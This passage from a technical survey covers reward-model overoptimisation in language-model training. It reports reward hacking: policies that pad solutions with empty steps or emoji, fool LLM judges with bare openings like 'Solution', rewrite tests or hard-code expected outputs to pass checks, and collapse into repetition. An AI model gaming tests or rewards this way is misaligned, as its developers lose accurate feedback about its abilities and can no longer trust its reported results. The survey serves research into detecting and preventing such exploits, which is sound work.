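| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 51.7 | 37.3 | 34.8 | 59.2 | 45.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 50.0 | 39.8 | 32.4 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 50.6 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 63.4 | 50.0 |
| WorldPM-72B | 41.2 | 38.8 | 37.4 | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| POLAR-7B | 72.3 | 62.0 | 45.7 | 70.7 | 56.0 |

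All five conventional reward models raised AlpacaEval scores by at least 17 points. Four lowered Arena-Hard scores, and four lowered FoFo scores. The average over the study's 20 benchmarks still rose slightly for all five, because large gains on a few judged benchmarks outweighed losses elsewhere.

A poor match between reward model and policy is a more likely cause of these losses than a small number of comparisons. The InternLM reward models learned from more than 2.4 million comparisons. The paper's description of the Skywork models gives 80,000 (although another of its tables gives 40 million for the smaller one), yet HumanEval fell further with the InternLM models. When InternLM2-Reward-7B trained a policy from its own family, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, both FoFo and HumanEval improved. With Llama and two Qwen policies, both fell. This fits the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found, but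 mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because MATH-500 fell with all four policies, including the one from the same family.

POLAR also had the advantage of reference answers, which the other reward models did not use in their best runs. To find out how much these contributed, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the policies to imitate the references directly, with no reward model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlpacaEval rose from 37.0 to 56.4, nearly as much as with the conventional reward models. But its score on WildBench, another benchmark that uses a language-model judge, fell from 24.3 to 2.8, and HumanEval fell from 84.2 to 76.2. Imitating a strong model's answers can therefore raise AlpacaEval while lowering other scores, so this pattern alone is not enough to diagnose a bad reward model.

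### When preferences conflict with constraints

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a training recipe for reasoning models, reports a much larger fall on IFEval. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 72-billion-parameter reward model, without a KL penalty. Arena-Hard rose from 71.7 to 89.9, while IFEval fell from 66.3 to 45.5. A second 8-billion-parameter model, which can also answer without reasoning first, lost almost as much on IFEval. Neither model had collapsed in general. The first gained 3.5 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 10.6 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

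The researchers give two reasons for the fall. The prompts used in reinforcement learning resembled those in IFEval, and the reward model favoured qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict constraints. Together these would teach the policy to put general appeal ahead of exact instructions on requests much like the test's. The problem was what the reward measured, and nothing in the experiment suggests there were too few comparisons. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped much, but comparisons in which the more attractive answer loses because it breaks a constraint might have.

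A later stage of training used a program to check constraints and raised the first model's IFEval score to 83.3, at a cost of 3.6 points on Arena-Hard. The program's verdict alone had made a poor reward in early experiments, lowering scores for general quality. As the researchers point out, a badly written answer to a request for a summary within 300 words earns full reward if it is short enough. For the models that always reason first, they therefore combined the two signals:

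$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat R_i) & \text{if the program passes answer } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat R_i$ is the reward model's score, standardised across the eight answers to each prompt in the same way as GRPO's advantages. The reward is 0 for an answer that breaks a constraint, whatever its score, and between 1 and 2 for an answer that passes, depending on how its score compares with the others.

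A large loss on IFEval is avoidable. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. They put training against a preference reward last because they considered that reward the easiest to exploit. This last stage raised the score on Arena-Hard v2's hard prompts from 83.1 to 89.1, and on creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0. IFEval was 94.5 after the earlier instruction-following stage and 95.4 in the finished model. On IFBench, a harder test with less familiar constraints, the score slipped from 77.8 to 76.9. Three tool-use stages came between the instruction-following and preference stages, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the preference reward, but they rule out a large net loss. *Rufus-Air* also differs from *Nemotron-Cascade* in model size, data and reward, so the order of the stages may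 not be why it avoided a large loss.

### A reward that ignores helpfulness

Answers can also get worse when the reward leaves out something that people want. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models to be safer. They computed the reward with Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that an answer has a given property. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the answer was harmful, and on all other prompts it was one minus the probability that the answer was a refusal.

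The policies became safer. In two runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 15.3%. But the policies' ordinary answers became much shorter and lost most comparisons with the starting model's answers. Each pair of figures in the table comes from two runs with different random seeds, and a win rate of 50% would mean no change.

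| Policy and reward | AlpacaEval win rate against starting model | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 50% | 444 |
| Llama, safety reward | 22.7%, 34.1% | 183, 283 |
| Llama, safety and helpfulness | 59.4%, 53.2% | 316, 307 |
| Qwen, starting model | 50% | 432 |
| Qwen, safety reward | 16.8%, 19.7% | 171, 221 |
| Qwen, safety and helpfulness | 44.1%, 46.5% | 301, 297 |

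The reward had no term for helpfulness. On a harmless prompt, a one-line reply and a full explanation could earn almost the same reward as long as neither looked like a refusal, so nothing stopped the policy from dropping useful detail. Adding a helpfulness score from Jev for these prompts recovered most of the lost instruction-following score on Qwen and more than all of it on Llama. Limited preference data did not cause the drop, because the researchers trained no reward model.

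Even then, the answers stayed about 30% shorter than the starting model's. One possible reason is that training cut answers off at 512 tokens, which would have made long answers look incomplete. Llama's shorter answers still won more than half of their comparisons, so length alone did not determine the judge's choices. The judge may still have been somewhat biased toward longer answers, in which case the win rates of the policies with the shortest answers exaggerate the damage. The researchers did not check this judge against human preferences.

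### When the judge shares the reward model's biases

A judge can also miss damage if it shares a bias with the reward model. Suppose training makes answers so long that their true quality falls by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The reward model overvalues length, so its score rises anyway. If the judge also overvalues length and adds 1.5 points for it, the judge's score rises by 1. The judge then prefers the new answers $\sigma(1) \approx 73\%$ of the time, while people would prefer them only $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 38\%$ of the time. The benchmark score keeps rising as the policy exploits the shared bias more.

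*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports results that fit this account. Its reward models learned mostly from GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 was also the judge for AlpacaEval 2. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty, the AlpacaEval 2 score was highest at the weakest setting, while the GSM8K score fell. They also trained one policy for three passes over the prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout, but its GSM8K score peaked after one pass and its IFEval score after about half a pass. Choosing the checkpoint by AlpacaEval 2 would therefore have meant training about six times as long as choosing it by IFEval.

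The researchers think the weaker penalty had this effect because the reward model's training data matched the judge. Some of the gain may still have been real, since answers can become more helpful in ways that neither IFEval nor a mathematics test measures. Repeating the comparison with human judges would settle the question, but the researchers did not do this.

Choosing a judge from another developer reduces the problem only if the two models make different mistakes. Lee, Moon and colleagues tested this for safety judgements. In a set of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15 of the same 30 when the researchers let it be unsure as often as Jev. If the two models' errors had been independent, it would have missed about three. This shows that models from different developers can make closely related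 errors, though the result may not carry over from harm to judgements of style or helpfulness.

IFEval is a useful companion to AlpacaEval because it checks answers with a program, which doesn't have a judge's bias toward lists or long explanations. However, it covers only constraints that a program can check. People can review everything else, and they can find both harmful answers that automatic judges missed and harmless ones that the judges flagged. Lee, Moon and colleagues had two annotators label 200 answers from late in training. The final labels marked as harmful ten answers that Jev had confidently passed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one. The audit also showed that a second automatic judge had flagged too many answers. Of 60 answers that Jev had passed and this judge had flagged, people labelled only 13.3% as harmful.

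The two annotators often disagreed, so their labels are weak evidence. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They did not both label any of the ten missed answers as harmful.

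## What happens to mathematics and coding scores?

Disagreement between judges matters much less in mathematics and coding, because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, without using the reward model. If the learned reward rises while fewer answers pass the check, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model. The check also takes so little compute that it can serve as a gold reward at every training step.

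Developers can also train on such checks directly, as verifiable rewards. They still try learned rewards for reasoning, partly because checking the final answer doesn't show where a long solution went wrong, and partly because simple programs fail to recognise some correct answers. A learned reward can come from a model that scores the whole solution, a model that scores each step, or a language model that compares the answer with a reference.

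Even a reliable check will not reveal a collapse if researchers report only their best checkpoint. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, rewarded models for features of their own output, such as brevity or confidence, without using correct answers. Rewarding brevity alone raised the overall accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 41.0% to 63.1% across six mathematics benchmarks, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 62.6%. But every reward that didn't use correct answers eventually led to collapse on the validation problems, so the researchers stopped each run at its peak and reported that score. An early rise in benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence that a reward measures correctness.

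### Scores for whole solutions

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added learned rewards to a correctness check. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, using PPO with a KL penalty, and measured its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

The solution-level reward model was a network trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Its training data were solutions sampled from a language model, each labelled right or wrong by its final answer. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 5 points and the reward model added at most 1.

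The reward model made no difference to the policy's accuracy, which rose from 24.9% before training to 30.6% with or without it. According to the researchers, this is because the reward model only estimates what the check already establishes. The policy also had nothing to gain by exploiting the reward model, since the weights gave a wrong solution at most 1 point and a correct one at least 5.

A solution-level reward has no such safeguard when it is the only reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Havrilla and colleagues in which PPO against a reward model alone made performance worse. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with a language-model judge, accuracy on held-out problems also fell as the judge's rewards rose.

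### Scores for each step

A step-level reward model, often called a process reward model, scores every step of a solution. This gives the policy much more feedback but also many more opportunities to collect undeserved reward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues trained their reward model on labels that showed whether a solution could still succeed after a given step, not whether the step helped. For each step of a sampled solution, they had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point, and they labeled the step correct if any attempt reached the correct answer. If a mistake leaves only a 25% chance of finishing correctly, at least one of the eight attempts will still succeed about 90% of the time, because $1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$. The mistaken step therefore usually gets a positive label. A step that contributes nothing also tends to get one, because it barely changes the chance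 of success.

The table gives accuracy on MATH when the policy always picks its most probable next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and solution score | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Correct answer and normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
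| Correct answer and bounded step scores | 31.4% |

Adding raw step scores cut accuracy to less than half its starting value within one pass through the training problems. The researchers report this early result because performance was worse later. Accuracy fell less when the policy sampled its answers at random, from 16.8% to 14.7%, but rewarding only correct answers had raised this sampled accuracy to 27.1%.

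The policy had learned to write large numbers of tiny steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps that amounted to "understand the pattern" and "solve", which the reward model scored above 0.9. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the policy's total reward was the sum over all steps, so each one still added to it. One such answer earned 146 points. A correct solution with five steps scoring 0.95 each earns 9.75 points, including 5 for its answer, which is less than the 12 points earned by a hundred empty steps at 0.12.

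Adding up the step scores turned a small error into an unlimited reward, so no single step needed an absurdly high score. The reward model even ranked the emoji well below a sensible step.

Two changes to the calculation removed this incentive without retraining the reward model. One subtracts a threshold from every score and sets anything still positive to zero, so that a good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something. The other replaces each score by its difference from the next step's score. In the sum, the intermediate scores then cancel:

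$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1.$$

The step scores contribute only $r_1$, which is at most 1, however many steps the policy writes. The last of the $K$ steps earns no step score because the answer check covers it. With both changes, accuracy recovered from 11.2% to 31.4%, an increase far too large to be chance. The final accuracy is less than a point above that of training on correct answers alone, and a gap that small could be chance in a single run.

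### Judging a solution by its worst step

A better step-level reward model does not remove the problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps that people had marked as right or wrong. The model beat the previous best score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. When it chose among 1,024 answers from another model, accuracy on MATH rose from 42.4% to 62.6%.

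The researchers then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. With summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

In one example, the answer has three steps of preparatory remarks followed by six steps that attempt a solution. The remarks score well, while the wrong steps in the solution get negative scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. Training therefore made the remarks more likely and the solution steps less likely, and the policy learned to discuss the problem without ever attempting it.

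Cheng and colleagues point out that developers who use step scores to choose between finished solutions usually judge each solution by its worst step. They trained the policy on the same quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big].$$

Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. Extra steps can no longer add reward, and strong early steps cannot make up for a later mistake. With this change, training on step scores alone stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone.

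The policy still found an exploit. At step 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the step reward kept rising, and the same thing happened in all the experiments that relied on step scores alone. The policy was now replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Such a reply contains no mistaken step, so its lowest step score is high. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's architecture. The model scores each step after reading only the text up to that point, so the score cannot reflect that no solution follows. Training data made up of attempts at mathematics problems would also teach the model little about replies that don't attempt the problem.

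Checking the final answers to a random tenth of the problems prevented this failure. The same checks did not help when the step scores were summed, and that run also collapsed at step 25. A small amount of reliable reward could therefore correct an exploit that emerged slowly, but not one that increased the reward from the start.

The mixed reward also produced the highest average score, 53.3%, but almost all of this advantage comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The policy trained with the mixed reward scored 82.5% on AMC23, while the other two rewards gave 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three rewards average between 45% and 46%. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the mixed reward improves stability than that it improves accuracy.

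Correct answers can set off a collapse. In another run, the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores and trained Qwen2.5-7B while checking answers to a tenth of the problems. At training step 361, some long and highly repetitive answers began to pass the check. Four steps later, accuracy fell sharply. The rewards fell with it, so this was not overoptimisation. Giving repetitive answers no reward did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed. The step-level reward model could have penalised the repetition, but Cheng and colleagues note that its training data contained no such patterns. People had labelled every step in that data by hand, but the answers covered too narrow a range.

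### Language models as verifiers

A program that compares final answers has to recognise that 0.5, ½ and "one half" are the same. On VerifyBench, a human-checked benchmark of such judgements, the rule-based program Math-Verify was right 67% of the time, while good language models scored about 95%. Many developers therefore give a language model the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and ask whether the answers match. The policy earns a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

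Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a policy this way with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and the run collapsed. The policy's KL divergence rose sharply, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote only openings, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept approving them. They contain no answer, so they would all fail a comparison with the correct solutions.

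The researchers then tested several judges on five sets of questions, using ten such replies that should always be rejected, including a colon and a blank space.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty replies accepted, average | Empty replies accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
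| Same 7B model, trained on 160,000 judgements | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Same 7B model, trained on 20,000 more examples of openings | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The 72-billion-parameter judge agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did on ordinary answers, but it accepted two thirds of the answers that made no attempt at the problem. On MATH, it accepted the single word "Solution" 88.6% of the time. A policy that tried to solve the problems would need an accuracy of nearly 90% to receive the same average reward. Once a few sampled answers consist only of such an opening, training is likely to reinforce them.

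Some plausible defences worked much better on some sets of questions than on others. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had the judge reason before its verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts. For the larger Qwen judge, this cut false acceptances from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of general questions but raised them from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For the seven-billion-parameter judge, the rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked far better in mathematics, cutting the larger judge's rate on GSM8K to zero. This is possibly because the judge, when shown the question, sometimes checked whether the reference answer solved it and ignored the policy's reply. Removing the question helped much less on another set of general questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Many such questions are also hard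 to judge without seeing them.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to under-training. Both judges started from the same model and were trained on the same 160,000 judgements of ordinary answers. The judge in the last row was also trained on 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions, all labelled "no". These extra examples included none of the ten test replies, but they reduced the worst error rate from 11.5% to 2.9% without making the judge noticeably worse at its normal work.

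A list of ten replies is still a weaker test than a policy that searches for new replies. Zhang, Huo and colleagues attacked a reward model that gave random tokens low scores, but optimisation still found gibberish that it scored highly. The judges here also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make different mistakes.

### Why might a learned reward beat a few tests?

In coding, the usual check is a test suite, which runs the program on several inputs and compares each output with the expected one. A test suite is reliable only if it catches most wrong programs.

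Suppose 20% of a policy's programs are correct, and a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing any one test. If passes are independent, a wrong program passes all three tests in a suite 12.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 programs, 200 correct ones and 100 wrong ones then earn the reward, so a third of the rewarded programs are wrong. A learned reward model that accepts 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones would instead reward 180 correct programs and 40 wrong ones, so only 18% of the rewarded programs would be wrong.

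A learned model could plausibly do this because it can draw on thousands of other problems. It may detect a common mistake that all three tests miss, such as a loop that stops one item too early. It can also give partial credit, which helps when almost every program fails and the tests return only zeros.

But these rates describe the programs that the policy writes before training, and rare exploits hardly affect them. A learned reward model scores a program without running it, so it might always accept functions with thorough comments and no working code. Training would favour such functions because they always earn the reward, while the average program earns it only 22% of the time. The reward that is more accurate at the start of training can therefore be worse than the other by the end.

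All five general-purpose reward models that Dou and colleagues used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Those models were built to predict preferences across many kinds of request, so the result is only weak evidence about a reward model trained on test outcomes.

A policy can also exploit tests if it can see or change them. It can write a program that hard-codes the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. Hiding the tests prevents this, but a policy needs only the scores from a learned reward model to discover what that model rewards.

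### Cheating on weak tests

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small coding task to measure this kind of cheating exactly. The policy has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It works with two files, one containing the puzzle and the other the test. The proxy reward is whether the test passes after the policy has edited the files. The true reward is whether the expression solves the original puzzle, which a separate program can check. A policy can earn the proxy reward without solving the original puzzle by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

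When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight instruction-tuned models, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzles despite the weak test. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the models before reinforcement learning, using the 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats. After this fine-tuning, several models that had not cheated before began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B still did not cheat, and some smaller models cheated only occasionally.

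Another experiment suggests that the cheating examples were responsible. When the researchers removed them before fine-tuning and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the policy solved about 78% of the puzzles. The test had the same weakness in both runs, so whether the policy exploited it depended on what the policy had learned earlier. Similarly, a policy can exploit a flaw in a learned reward model only if it sometimes writes answers that trigger the flaw.

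Khalifa and colleagues next tested the trained models on HumanEval problems, which were not used in training. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to check the programs that passed the visible tests for cheating, such as simply returning the expected values.

| Model | Share of passing programs that cheated, before training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
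|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

Qwen3-8B rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. The method of cheating also changed. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost always rewritten the test, while on HumanEval the models copied expected outputs into their programs. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward rather than one particular trick.

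The transfer may be narrower than that suggests, because the HumanEval problems used the same kind of file layout and instructions as the puzzles. The cheating rates also depend on GPT-5-nano's verdicts, which agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.60 to 0.81. The rates don't measure accuracy either, since a model that cheated on problems it would otherwise have failed would have a higher cheating rate but produce no fewer working programs.

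### How far does a collapse in mathematics spread?

The *Countdown-Code* models carried over a habit of cheating, but a collapsed policy may also lose abilities that its training never targeted. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 mathematics problems with three different rewards and testing it before and after collapse.

The self-certainty and entropy rewards both favored confidence. The self-certainty reward was higher when the policy's next-token probabilities were further from uniform, and the entropy reward was higher when they were less spread out. The majority-vote reward went to answers that matched the most common answer among several samples. None of the rewards used correct answers or a learned reward model.

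In the table, LiveCodeBench tests programming, CRUX tests reasoning about code, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects.

| Reward and stage | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUX | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.2 | 26.2 | 11.0 | 38.9 | 47.2 |
| Self-certainty, before collapse | 68.4 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Self-certainty, after collapse | 2.8 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 29.7 |
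| Entropy, before collapse | 76.6 | 82.8 | 26.4 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| Entropy, after collapse | 2.8 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 31.8 | 28.1 |
| Majority vote, before collapse | 73.4 | 64.1 | 26.2 | 53.0 | 51.1 |
| Majority vote, after collapse | 2.8 | 4.9 | 24.4 | 52.8 | 50.2 |

All three policies lost nearly all their accuracy in mathematics, but their losses on other tasks differed greatly. The two confidence rewards had trained the policy to repeat itself, since a phrase it has already written several times is easy to predict. The repetition carried over to other tasks. MMLU-Pro scores fell by about 20 points with both rewards, and CRUX scores fell by 42 points with self-certainty and 19 with entropy.

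After the majority-vote collapse, the other benchmark scores hardly changed. The policy had learned to put the same wrong answer in the box the prompt requested for the final result, which guaranteed that its samples agreed. In one example from a larger model, the policy worked through a fraction problem, correctly reached 142, and then wrote 0 in the box. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the other scores hardly changed because those benchmarks do not take answers from such a box. The score of 2.8 on MATH-500 therefore exaggerates how much mathematical ability the policy had lost. Grading the working separately from the boxed answer would better show what remained.

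After the self-certainty collapse, the LiveCodeBench score was almost 12 points below its level earlier in training but still three points higher than before any training. An untrained base model may score low partly because its answers are in the wrong format, so some of the remaining gain could come from better formatting. On CRUX and MMLU-Pro, the policy scored clearly lower than the starting model after training with either confidence reward.

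The rewards were self-generated, so these results don't measure how often an under-trained reward model causes either kind of collapse. But the policy keeps a habit after training ends, whatever reward produced it, so a reward model that favours repetition would probably damage other tasks too. One that favours a trick confined to a single answer format might leave them largely intact. The measurements come from one small model and one training set, so the size of the losses may differ with other models or training sets.

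Mathematics and coding scores can also improve while other abilities decline, as they did when the Nemotron-Cascade model got much worse on IFEval. So neither a stable mathematics score nor a collapsed one reliably shows what happened to a model's other abilities.

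## Do ensembles of reward models prevent collapse?

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one. If the models overrate different bad answers, combining their scores reduces the effect of each model's errors, so the policy gains less by exploiting them. Ensembles have reduced overoptimisation in most published experiments, and in some they have stopped it. They fail when all the models overrate the same answers, which is common among models with similar training.

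### Disagreement between reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size. The models had nearly equal accuracy but often preferred different answers, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. When choosing the best of 16 Reddit summaries, pairs of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% if they came from different runs.

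The disagreement between these models reveals undeserved reward. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks an average of 2.21 points higher than random summaries. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 1.96 points above random, and models from different runs scored them 1.68 points above. Rescoring therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent gain when the second model had different pretraining, but only a ninth when it had the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to underspecification, meaning that the training comparisons don't determine the scores of unfamiliar answers.

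### Four ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the $k$ scores. The median takes the middle score, and the minimum, or worst-case rule, takes the lowest. A fourth rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the scores, the sum divided by $k$ is their variance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance.

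Suppose that five reward models score three answers. Answer A is good, and B and C are both bad.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B (bad) | 5.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.61 |
| C (bad) | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because a single score of 5.0 outweighs four low ones, while the other three rules rank A above B. But all four rules put C first, since every model overrates it by a similar amount. A rule that rejected C would also have to reject any good answer with the same five scores.

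Taking the minimum score can also reject a good answer. One with scores of 0.5, 3.5, 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8 loses to A because one model underrates it. The variance penalty keeps it ahead of A, at 2.02, but the strength of that penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so a value of $\lambda$ that works for one set of reward models may be far too strong for another.

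The worst-case rule can also fail because each model can shift all its scores for a prompt by its own constant. If the first model in the example subtracted 10 from its three scores, its score would always be the lowest, and the worst-case rule would choose B, the answer that this model overrates most. The ranking by mean score would not change. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

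### Strong results with simulated preferences

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. They followed Gao and colleagues' design. A seven-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers that a 1.4-billion-parameter policy had written to 46,000 prompts. In the main experiments, the researchers then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on identical data, varying only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples.

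Under best-of-n, with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy labels. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. The share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer had the higher gold score is a better guide. With noisy labels, that share was about 58% for all three rules, a clear but moderate advantage. It rose to 72–74% for the mean and the variance penalty when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters.

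The choice of rule mattered more under PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without visibly reducing performance, and the gold score stayed stable when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, and the policy improved much less.

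The spread of the scores during training suggests why the cautious rules did better. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers like B, which only some of the models overrated.

With an ensemble, the researchers also didn't have to guess which single reward model to trust. When they ran best-of-n against each of the five models separately, using clean labels, the model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. Choosing a single model by its held-out loss would therefore have meant rejecting a robust one. Ensembles of four models worked noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model helped little.

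Coste and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Larger datasets raised the final gold score, and ensembles raised it further but did not replace the need for more comparisons. They compared only final scores, so the experiment does not show how few comparisons an ensemble can work with. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the minimum Gao and colleagues found, each reward model would have learned almost nothing, so combining five would probably not help much.

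### Habits that survived ensembling

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and got more mixed results. They compared single reward models with two kinds of five-model ensemble. In one kind, the members shared a pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In the other, each member had its own pretraining run. The table shows how a larger reward model scored the summaries of policies trained against the ensemble mean as the KL coefficient $\beta$ decreased.

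| Reward model size | $\beta$ | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

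With the smallest reward models, quality fell sharply at $\beta = 0.01$ for the single model and both ensembles. A strong penalty of 0.5, which hardly let the policy change, gave a score of about −0.96. At 0.01, the single model and the ensemble with shared pretraining both produced policies that scored far below that. The ensemble with different pretraining produced one that scored slightly above it, but lower than at 0.03. With the 770-million-parameter models, quality kept improving as the penalty weakened only for this more diverse ensemble. Diversity and size both affected the penalty at which quality began to fall, and with the largest models, which had three billion parameters, the summaries still improved at 0.01 even with a single model.

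These figures probably understate the damage. When the researchers used Google's PaLM 2 as a second judge, they saw more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

Under best-of-64, varying the models' pretraining mattered more than whether their scores were combined by mean or minimum. Summaries chosen by a single three-billion-parameter model beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time, according to the larger reward model. Choosing by the mean score of five models raised this to 87.3% when they shared the same pretraining and 90.0% when their pretraining differed. Using the minimum score of the five models with different pretraining gave 88.3%.

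The researchers then looked for habits that the policies had developed, and found several that the more diverse ensemble did not prevent:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness comparisons contained a list. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did.
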